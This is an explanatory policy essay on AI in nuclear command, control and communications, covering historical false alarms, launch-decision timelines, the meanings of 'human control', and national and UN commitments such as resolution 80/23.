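# Human control over AI in nuclear command, control and communications: acceptable and unacceptable uses

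## Nuclear command and control, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, computers, communication links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. The nine states with nuclear weapons keep most details of their NC3 systems secret. The United States has published by far the most, so public knowledge of NC3 is largely about the American system.

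*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions that the US government assigns to NC3: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and managing the forces. Computers have helped with this work for decades, and the current debate is about which further jobs AI should do. These range from predicting when equipment will fail, a use that hardly anyone opposes, to ordering a launch, which hardly anyone defends.

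### One suspected attack, minute by minute

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, gave an unofficial estimate of how the United States would use that time.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the missiles' hot exhaust |
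| 4 | Warning teams state their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers reach the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order |
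| 20–22 | Crews check the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

The satellites detect the heat of a burning engine, while the radars detect a solid object, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) explains that US procedure requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles before officers treat a warning as a viable threat. Analysts also consider whether an attack makes sense given world events.

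If the officers don't dismiss the warning, more senior people join their conference calls. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels. Duty officers handle a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brings in the president, and as of October 1980 nobody had convened one.

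The president then picks from a library of prepared strike options, some of which planners can adapt during a crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), advisers may counsel the president, but the president alone decides, and the military must then transmit and carry out the order. The president's identity codes are on a card that stays on or near the president. Blair estimates that the order is half the length of a tweet. Missile crews check it against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together. Nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch.

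The president has only minutes to decide if the goal is to fire the silo missiles before Russian warheads can destroy them; otherwise, the short deadline does not apply. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Chambers and colleagues object to the idea that the process moves steadily toward a launch. In their account, officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and a president can always wait. That is true, but a president who waits past the deadline risks losing the silo missiles.

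### Launch on warning

That option is launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Lewis and some others call it "launch under attack". It entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to records that the National Security Archive (2019) collected. The option exists because silos cannot move. An enemy who knows where they are might hope to destroy the missiles on the ground, but will be less hopeful if the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive.

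The objection is that a president would be taking an irreversible step based on sensor data. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), critics fear that a launch on false warning would start a global nuclear war, while defenders answer that prompt options are not dangerous in themselves because the president can delay. Chambers and colleagues defend keeping the option, but add that US policy across several administrations has been not to rely on it, because the bombers and especially the submarines form a second-strike force that should survive an attack and retaliate. They argue that the pressure to launch quickly would be high only in a massive strike on US nuclear forces, which they consider extremely unlikely. The option's existence is well documented, but it is unclear how ready any president would be to use it, and Hays notes that the US government keeps this vague on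 purpose.

Shorter missile flights leave less time for every step. Basic physics gives a rough figure for India and Pakistan. A missile that covers a distance *R* on its most efficient arc is in flight for about √(2*R*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, if one ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns. Islamabad and New Delhi are a little under 700 km apart, which gives just over six minutes, and the engine burn adds perhaps one more. On Blair's timeline, officers would still be placing calls at minute seven, the president would not have been briefed, and radars would not have confirmed anything.

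Neither India nor Pakistan publishes its procedures, so the following is inference. A leader in either country who wanted to launch on warning would have to drop steps by trusting a single sensor, skipping the conference, or giving someone else launch authority in advance. The alternative is to give up launching on warning and protect enough weapons to retaliate after an attack.

American officials faced such a short warning on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979), then military assistant to the national security adviser, described answering the phone at four in the morning and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered adding the defense secretary to the call but decided against it because no second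 radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attribute the false alarm to a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

### Always and never

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Hays gives the official terms for these requirements as positive control and negative control.

The two conflict. A satellite's detection threshold, for example, has to be low enough to catch every launch, but a low threshold also picks up fires, reflections and other heat sources, which leads to more false positives, or alarms with no attack behind them. Raising the threshold risks a false negative, a real attack that raises no alarm. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem". The rest of the chain has the same conflict. Checking with a second sensor filters out errors but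 takes minutes, and an enemy might destroy that sensor. Codes and two-person rules stop a rogue officer, but they also add points where a genuine order can fail.

Chambers and colleagues describe how a president could mistakenly launch because of a false or misread warning, or fail to decide in time when a strike would have helped.

The trade-off is only a tendency, and some design changes have made warheads both safer and more effective. Forces that can survive an attack make waiting less risky, which eases both worries. Much of the case for AI in early warning rests on a similar hope. Hays writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave more time for more people to confer.

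### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979 the warning display at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that was simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers. The simulation reached the live display by a route that nobody managed to reproduce. The paper corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape.

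Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for President Carter. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the satellites showed no launches, though both were working normally. Officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes. By then fighters had scrambled, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Kimball (2019) wrote that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces raised their alert level. Brown is the better source on this point because he was writing within two weeks of the event with the reports to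 hand, although he had an interest in sounding reassuring.

In June 1980 a computer chip failed at NORAD. NORAD's equipment continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had apparently already landed.

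Staff at the command posts worked out within minutes that the numbers were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, the staff could tell because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would follow, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending out. Three days later, the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

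Hart and Goldwater thought the system had worked, since people caught the machine's error and nobody did anything irrevocable. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reviews the same records and is more critical. Operators could see direct sensor data that showed no attack, yet they still gave weight to random numbers on a screen. At 2:49 a.m., when everyone reportedly already disbelieved the data, the Pentagon duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference. The episode lasted 33 minutes, longer than the missiles would have taken to arrive. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". That is too strong as a judgment on the risk of launch, because the United States did not come close to launching, but it is fair as a comment on how long trained people can go on following a checklist after they have stopped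 believing the alarm.

(One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a famous 3 a.m. phone call. The National Security Archive puts the call in November 1979 and Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980. The hour certainly suits June.)

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. It had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds over missile silos in Montana. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that the satellites were not fully trustworthy, and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was weaker evidence than it sounds, because it could not have detected missiles until some minutes later. Petrov was partly guessing,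 and told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

Petrov's job was to report warnings, and he could not launch anything, although popular accounts often have him deciding whether to fire back. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* recounts that the computer had already alerted the general staff automatically by the time he called. Several levels of command stood between his post and a decision. Soviet planning at the time also seems to have relied on retaliating after warheads had landed, not on warning alone. Petrov's call was still brave, because he contradicted a system whose designers were proud of having left the assessment to computers. Nobody knows what the leadership would have done with a confirmed alarm.

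### From fixed rules to machine learning

All three alarms came from ordinary computing. The American satellites compared each heat source with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile early warning as still rule-based, meaning that engineers set the alarm conditions in advance, the same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can read the rule.

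In machine learning, developers show a program many examples instead of writing its rules. The program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Language models are machine-learning systems trained on huge amounts of text, and they can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Agents are systems, usually built around a language model, that use other software to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision.

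A learned classifier could sort satellite detections at minute one. Software could merge radar, satellite and intelligence data while officers assess the threat. A language model could summarise the situation for the president's conference or draft strike options, and an agent could reroute messages around damaged links.

It is less clear how much of this states intend to do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with the March 2025 testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which Hays quotes. Cotton said that the command will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Shanahan is more worried that AI will enter indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3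 systems, and many ordinary intelligence and military networks feed into them. A language model might shape an intelligence summary long before it reaches a leader, who might rely on it without ever knowing that AI was involved.

Three weaknesses of machine learning matter especially here. One is opacity. In 1980 a call to NORAD could in principle settle whether a warning was real, because people there could look at the sensors. Podvig asks what happens if the screen shows a sophisticated algorithm's assessment and the people at NORAD don't know how it was reached either. Podvig also allows that the difference from older technology may be one of degree, and the record partly supports this. Nobody reproduced the 1979 failure, and Brown had to tell Carter in 1980 that the suspect chip would not fail again under test. Still, only the faults in the older equipment were hard to explain, whereas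 a large neural network is hard to explain even when it is working normally.

Another weakness is unreliability outside the training data. Good test results show that a model can handle inputs like those it learned from. Faced with a new type of missile, a half-jammed sensor or an odd angle of sunlight, it may be wrong without indicating any uncertainty. Fixed rules have this problem too, as the 1983 false alarm showed. But engineers can list what a fixed rule checks for, and an enemy has more ways to exploit a learned model, such as tampering with its training data.

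Developers also have no real examples of a nuclear missile attack to train the model on, because no state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. They have plenty of data on other launches, since states test missiles, send up satellites and fire conventional missiles in war. For attacks, they have to use simulations, which reflect what their designers expect an attack to look like. Testing the model on more simulations will not reveal where those expectations are wrong.

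Human officers have never seen a nuclear missile attack either, but they can draw on general knowledge, such as Petrov's belief that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Language models have a good deal of this knowledge, which is part of their appeal, while narrow classifiers have none. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. They have become much more capable since, which may well have made them less brittle, but has done less to help an officer with a few minutes left understand why a model gave its answer.

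## What human control means

Nearly everyone who writes about AI in NC3 wants humans to stay in control. They use at least four terms for this, and the terms are not interchangeable:

- *Human in the loop* means that a step cannot happen until a person acts to approve it.
- *Human on the loop* means that a machine proceeds unless a supervising person stops it.
- *Human judgement* means that an informed person decided to use force at some point beforehand, though not necessarily shot by shot.
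- *Meaningful human control* means that the person has the information, time, authority and real ability to decide otherwise.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could track. In that mode nobody approves each shot, so there is no human in the loop, but there is still a human on the loop, who can switch the gun back. There is also human judgement, because someone decided the ship needed automatic fire. A missile that searches for its own target after launch, with no radio link, has no human in the loop or on the loop. Horowitz still counts this as human judgement, since a commander authorised the attack and an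 operator fired.

An officer who presses a button whenever the screen turns red is in the loop, but Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not substantive control. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch treated some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to make a difference. Someone on the loop with an hour and good data may well have more control than someone in the loop with ten seconds. Still, having a human in the loop for a nuclear launch has one clear advantage, which is that no launch happens if that person is asleep, dead or undecided.

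### Terms borrowed from the debate on autonomous weapons

According to Hill and Gerras (2024), US leaders assured the public during the Cold War that a human in the loop would always control nuclear weapons. But most of the argument over what control requires comes from the debate about conventional autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates them. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

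The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", according to its managing partner (Moyes 2016, *Key elements of meaningful human control*). The phrase caught on partly because it was vague. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* describes it as a placeholder for the recognition that some human control is necessary, and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

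The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated a 2012 directive, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says that it deliberately omits "human in the loop". The US government has also consistently opposed "meaningful human control", arguing that the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. The objection is fair for guided weapons, since nobody supervises a homing missile in its last seconds. But "appropriate" could describe almost any level of judgment, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify the term.

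Congress may set requirements for human control in law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require ways for operators to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would also require monitoring data and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

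### What changes when the weapon is nuclear

The United States does promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says this covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Horowitz finds the phrase "in the loop" awkward even for nuclear weapons, but thinks it arguably makes sense there because the weapons are so destructive and it is so important that leaders at the highest level decide.

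Nuclear launch also warrants a stricter standard than a ship's missile defense because requiring a person to make the decision has little downside. A president would make it perhaps once in history, whereas a ship's crew may have to deal with dozens of missiles in a minute, and requiring human approval for each shot could get the ship sunk.

Nuclear weapons also change the point at which human control matters. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for human control over selecting and attacking targets. Nuclear planners select most targets long before a crisis, leaving the decision whether to launch at all, which depends heavily on warning and intelligence. A person could therefore keep full control of the launch order while a machine largely determined what that person believed. The word "informing" in the American promise seems to cover this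 risk. But no state has fully spelled out which actions count as critical, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

### Six conditions and three leaders

Roff and Moyes start their list of requirements with predictable, reliable and transparent technology and accurate information. In a UN summary of states' views that Su and colleagues describe, operators also need to know what the system can do and be able to interrupt or deactivate it. For a leader deciding on nuclear use, the requirements come to roughly six:

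- The information is adequate, and some of it comes from sources that would not all be wrong for the same reason.
- There is time to question it.
- The leader, or an adviser within reach, understands what the system does and how it tends to fail.
- The leader has the authority to refuse.
- Refusing leaves a workable alternative. A leader who expects to lose every weapon by waiting is free to wait only on paper.
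- Someone is accountable for the decision. According to CNAS (2021), the states in the UN talks agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, writes that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that they had to rely on them. Three hypothetical leaders illustrate the problem. The first has five minutes and a single machine-produced assessment that an attack is under way. The second has hours, but every report has passed through the same AI system. The third signed an order years ago for a machine to launch nuclear weapons if certain conditions are met.

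| Condition | Five minutes, one assessment | Hours, all sources filtered | Standing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | No | No, though there is plenty of it | None about the actual attack |
| Time | No | Yes | Yes at signing, none at launch |
| Understanding of the system | Only if learned beforehand | Possible, but hard to check | Possible at signing, then out of date |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Only while the leader can cancel |
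| Workable alternative | Depends on the forces | Probably | Yes at signing |
| Accountability | Clear in name | Blurred | Weak if the leader is dead or gone |

The leader with five minutes to decide is in the loop, and is in a similar position to a US president today, who would have about seven minutes by Blair's estimate. AI could make that position worse in a way that is easy to miss. If a model merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the United States would still have two independent sensors, but the president would see only one result and could not tell whether the sensors disagreed.

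Five minutes is still enough time for a leader to refuse, but not to make an informed decision to approve. A leader with submarines safely at sea can therefore refuse and lose comparatively little, whereas one whose whole arsenal sits in silos at known locations is under far more pressure to trust the machine. Because the same software leaves these two leaders with very different amounts of control, nobody can judge it without knowing what nuclear forces the leader has.

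Giving the leader hours to decide helps less if AI has filtered all the information. The leader can call the intelligence chief, the defence minister and the head of the warning centre, and hear the same mistake from all three. This leader may be more prone to overconfidence than the one with five minutes, who at least knows that there is only one assessment. Shanahan warns that AI spread across NC3 and the systems around it may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

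Leaders have always relied on filtered information. No president reads raw radar returns, and human analysts also leave things out and share assumptions. Filtering alone therefore cannot rule out meaningful control, which depends on whether the filters fail together and whether anyone can check the underlying data. In 1980 officers caught the false alarm partly because command posts were showing different numbers and people could check the sensors. Keeping one channel that the AI does not touch, and a few people who can read it, would restore much of the second leader's control at fairly low cost.

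The standing order is the hardest case for the idea of human judgement. The leader may have considered it for months with excellent advice, which is more deliberation than any president would manage in a crisis. An accountable human also authorised the use of force in advance, which meets the standard Horowitz applies to a homing missile. But the missile's commander knows which war is going on and roughly what the missile will meet in the next few minutes, while the leader who signed the order knows neither. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this difference by requiring autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. An order still in force ten years later would be hard to reconcile with any such limit.

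If a leader orders a nuclear strike in advance and human officers carry out the order, someone would at least be judging the situation at the time. The main worry about dead-hand systems, which are meant to retaliate after a state's leaders are killed, is that a machine would carry out the order without anyone making that judgment. Regular review and an easy way to cancel the order would help, but only while the leader is alive and in contact.

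Ordinary nuclear decisions also partly resemble standing orders, because the president chooses from options that planners wrote long before. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of both these plans and the decisions themselves. A president who carefully chooses among three options has limited control if a model drafted all three and nobody examined what it left out.

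### Starting a launch and blocking one

A machine that could block a launch would also take a decision away from a person, though many people find this less troubling. The Senate draft bars AI from deciding to start a launch but not from preventing one. The Pentagon goes further and requires autonomous weapons in general to break off an attack, or get more input from their operator, if they cannot complete it within their limits.

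There is a strong case for treating a machine that can only block a launch differently from one that can start a launch. Nobody can undo a launch, but a leader can usually find the fault behind a mistaken block and try again. And if the machine can only block, a launch still requires a human decision.

It matters what the machine checks, though. Permissive action links are devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. They enforce a decision that people have already made about who may use the weapon. A model that blocked a launch because it classed the warning as false would instead be overruling the president on whether the country was under attack.

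If the model wrongly blocked a launch, the state would fail to retaliate when its leader had ordered it to. An enemy who learned how to trigger the block might hope to attack without facing retaliation. Fear of that could lead a government to build a bypass or give more people launch authority, and either could leave it less safe than it was without the block. Leaders who know that the model stops mistaken launches may also take the absence of a block as approval, and so become more willing to go ahead with a launch.

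So control need not be fully symmetrical, but a state that means to keep a deterrent would find it hard to justify a block that no human can lift. In a milder design, the machine would flag an order and hold it until a second person confirmed it. That would fit the suggestion in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that states use AI to enhance human oversight. But confirmation would take time that a state relying on launch on warning does not have.

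### An illusion of safety?

Some critics think the whole formula is misleading. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that AI can produce false information, reason in ways operators can't see and be compromised by cyberattack, whether or not a human makes the final decision. They add that operators may trust it too much or too little. They argue that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also show that the risk of an accidental launch is below a set limit. Rautenbach (2023) takes a similar position in *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe*. Five months earlier, in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach had warned that flaws in AI could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

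Saltini and Pan take their remedy from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US regulator had set a benchmark for reactors of less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release. For an accidental nuclear launch, Saltini and Pan suggest one in ten million per year. To estimate the risk, engineers would list each event that could start an accident and multiply its frequency by the chance that all the later safeguards fail.

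Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system reports a false attack once a year. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, operators miss what the backups missed one time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch one time in 1,000. The risk is

1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million per year.

Now suppose the operators check the report with software that shares the backup's flaws, so they miss half the errors that get past the backup. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000. The operators are in the loop in both cases, which supports Saltini and Pan's complaint. The increase also shows why independent information should be one of the conditions for control, so the complaint is a much stronger objection to "human in the loop" than to "meaningful human control".

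Saltini and Pan's own remedy has a serious weakness, which they partly concede. The method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and states may be unable to quantify the risk with any confidence. No one can observe a one-in-ten-million-year event often enough to check the estimate, so a precise figure might create false confidence. A threshold alone would also permit a fully automatic launch system if its estimated risk were low enough. Saltini and Pan do not propose that, and want the United States and China to build on their commitment to human control, which seems the better way to use the estimates. Such estimates are useful for finding safeguards that could fail together, even if the final total is little more than a guess.

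### Does the formula legitimise nuclear use?

Su and colleagues report that officials of some states without nuclear weapons raised a different objection in closed meetings. The officials were concerned that insisting on human control may inadvertently legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their objections led the United States to leave a sentence on such control out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other states' support.

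Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argues that regulating the new risks from technology will never be enough and that states must eliminate nuclear weapons (Parke, 2023). Her concern is reasonable, because a promise to keep humans in control mostly commits nuclear states to what they already do, while letting them look responsible for it.

One reply is that wording can deal with the problem. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, quoted by Vox, said that "until nuclear weapons are eliminated" any decision on their use must rest with humans. That wording presents human control as a stopgap, without endorsing the weapons or their use. Another reply is that codes and two-person rules have made arsenals safer without committing anyone to the view that using them would be right. Parke would not accept this, since she also wants states to stop spending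 money on making arsenals "safer". The disagreement is about whether safer arsenals delay disarmament. Even if they do, it would be odd to try to save money by forgoing a rule against machine launches, because the rule costs almost nothing and the danger it addresses could arise before disarmament.

A call for meaningful human control can also put limits on the humans. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for such control because AI is fallible. It also asks that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force, because people are fallible too. The United States, where the president alone decides, would have to change its procedure to comply.

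## What governments have promised

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France adopted their current wording in 2022, China and Pakistan agreed to versions of the promise in 2024, and India made a short statement in 2025. Russia, Israel and North Korea appear to have made no such promise. The promises differ in how much of NC3 they cover, and none bans AI from it.

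### From one decision to the whole system

The best-known promise, and the narrowest, came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On Blair's timeline, this covers the few minutes in which the president deliberates and chooses. It leaves out the satellites, warning teams and briefing that come before, and the codes and crews that come after. An AI system could assess the warning, draft the options and recommend one without breaking the promise, as long as a person then chose.

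In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This covers the warning and briefing before a decision, as well as sending the order and launching the missiles after it. Under a strict reading, the promise would rule out the arrangement that failed in June 1980, when a NORAD computer sent missile counts to other command posts' screens with no human in between.

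Three months before the Pentagon published the review, the United States, France and the United Kingdom had used similar words in a joint working paper. They wrote it for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three states, Russia and China as nuclear powers. In it they promised "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop. This is looser, because someone who only watches a process and could object is still involved in it. The looser wording then went into the Blueprint for Action, which states could endorse at a 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Su and colleagues list France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that endorsed it. China did not endorse it.

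The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, has the broadest wording. It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

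Governments have said little about which uses their promises rule out, so the following comparison is an inference from the plain words of each text.

| Use of AI or automation | Biden–Xi: the decision | "Informing and executing" | Resolution 80/23: all of NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A machine launches on a leader's old standing order | Arguably permitted, since a person once decided | Forbidden, since nobody takes part in carrying it out | Probably forbidden |
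| AI sends the leader a threat assessment that nobody has checked | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted if someone oversees the system |
| AI drafts strike options, which planners review | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| An AI agent reroutes messages around damaged links with nobody supervising | Permitted | Depends on whether the messages are critical | Forbidden |
| Software predicts equipment failures for engineers | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

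Resolution 80/23 covers every routine message in the network, but it calls only for control and oversight of systems, which one supervisor with an off switch might provide for thousands of automated steps. The "informing and executing" wording covers fewer steps but calls for more human control at each. For a president with seven minutes to decide, it matters more that a person has checked the warning than that somebody oversees the network.

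The scope of resolution 80/23 also depends on what a state means by NC3, because the Assembly did not define the term. The American definition includes early warning, but in China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command-and-control systems. A Chinese official could therefore accept the whole resolution and still think that it does not apply to warning satellites.

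The word "critical" leaves a similar gap in the other wording. A government could decide that an intelligence summary written days before a crisis is not critical to informing the leader. Yet Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions through indirect routes like this one.

None of these texts bans AI from NC3. The Assembly's resolution 80/23 refers to NC3 systems "including those that integrate" AI. The British government's 2022 defence AI strategy promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI" in strategic systems, which suggests that the government expected some use. A ban would also stop work that the largest nuclear powers seem to want. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini in which American, Chinese and Russian sources all see a role for AI in early warning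 and command.

### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

The United States tried to win wider support for the "informing and executing" wording and then backed down. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that other states could endorse. The first version included a commitment to human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, but this was missing from the version that other states endorsed that November.

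The United States removed the sentence because officials of some non-nuclear states worried that it would legitimise nuclear use. As a result, the main American initiative on military AI no longer contained any promise about the weapons for which human control matters most.

Later texts addressed the problem by affirming the goal of nuclear disarmament. The REAIM blueprint says that its sentence on nuclear weapons is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of them. The UN General Assembly's two-page resolution 80/23 uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times. Zimbabwe's delegate still explained that voting for the resolution was not "a license for any use".

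### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the resolution and began consulting other states in July 2025. Its delegate introduced the draft on 30 October and stressed that it would not affect the budget or create any new process or mechanism (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

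On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Widest known promise |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Informing and executing (2022) |
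| United Kingdom | Against | Informing and executing (2022) |
| France | Against | Informing and executing (2022) |
| Russia | Against | None |
| Israel | Against | None |
| North Korea | Against | None |
| China | Abstained | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
| India | Abstained | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2025) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Informing and executing (2024, through REAIM) |

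The votes do not measure support for human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have the longest record of promising it in detail, but they voted against the resolution, even though its preamble quotes the French and British promise. In a January 2026 analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani report that the three states objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, and describe China's reasoning as similar.

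The complaint is accurate, since the only benefits of AI that the Assembly mentions are for disarmament, such as help with verifying it. But it cannot fully explain the votes, because other states shared the complaint and voted differently. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan's delegate said Japan had abstained because risks and opportunities need to be balanced. Switzerland's delegate also wanted more said about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but Switzerland voted in favour.

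Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. That seems right, and the nuclear powers most likely objected to the request that states publish their policies for putting human control into practice and inform other states about them. Although the Assembly made this voluntary and subject to national security, a government that had voted for the resolution would find it harder to refuse when other states asked how its system works.

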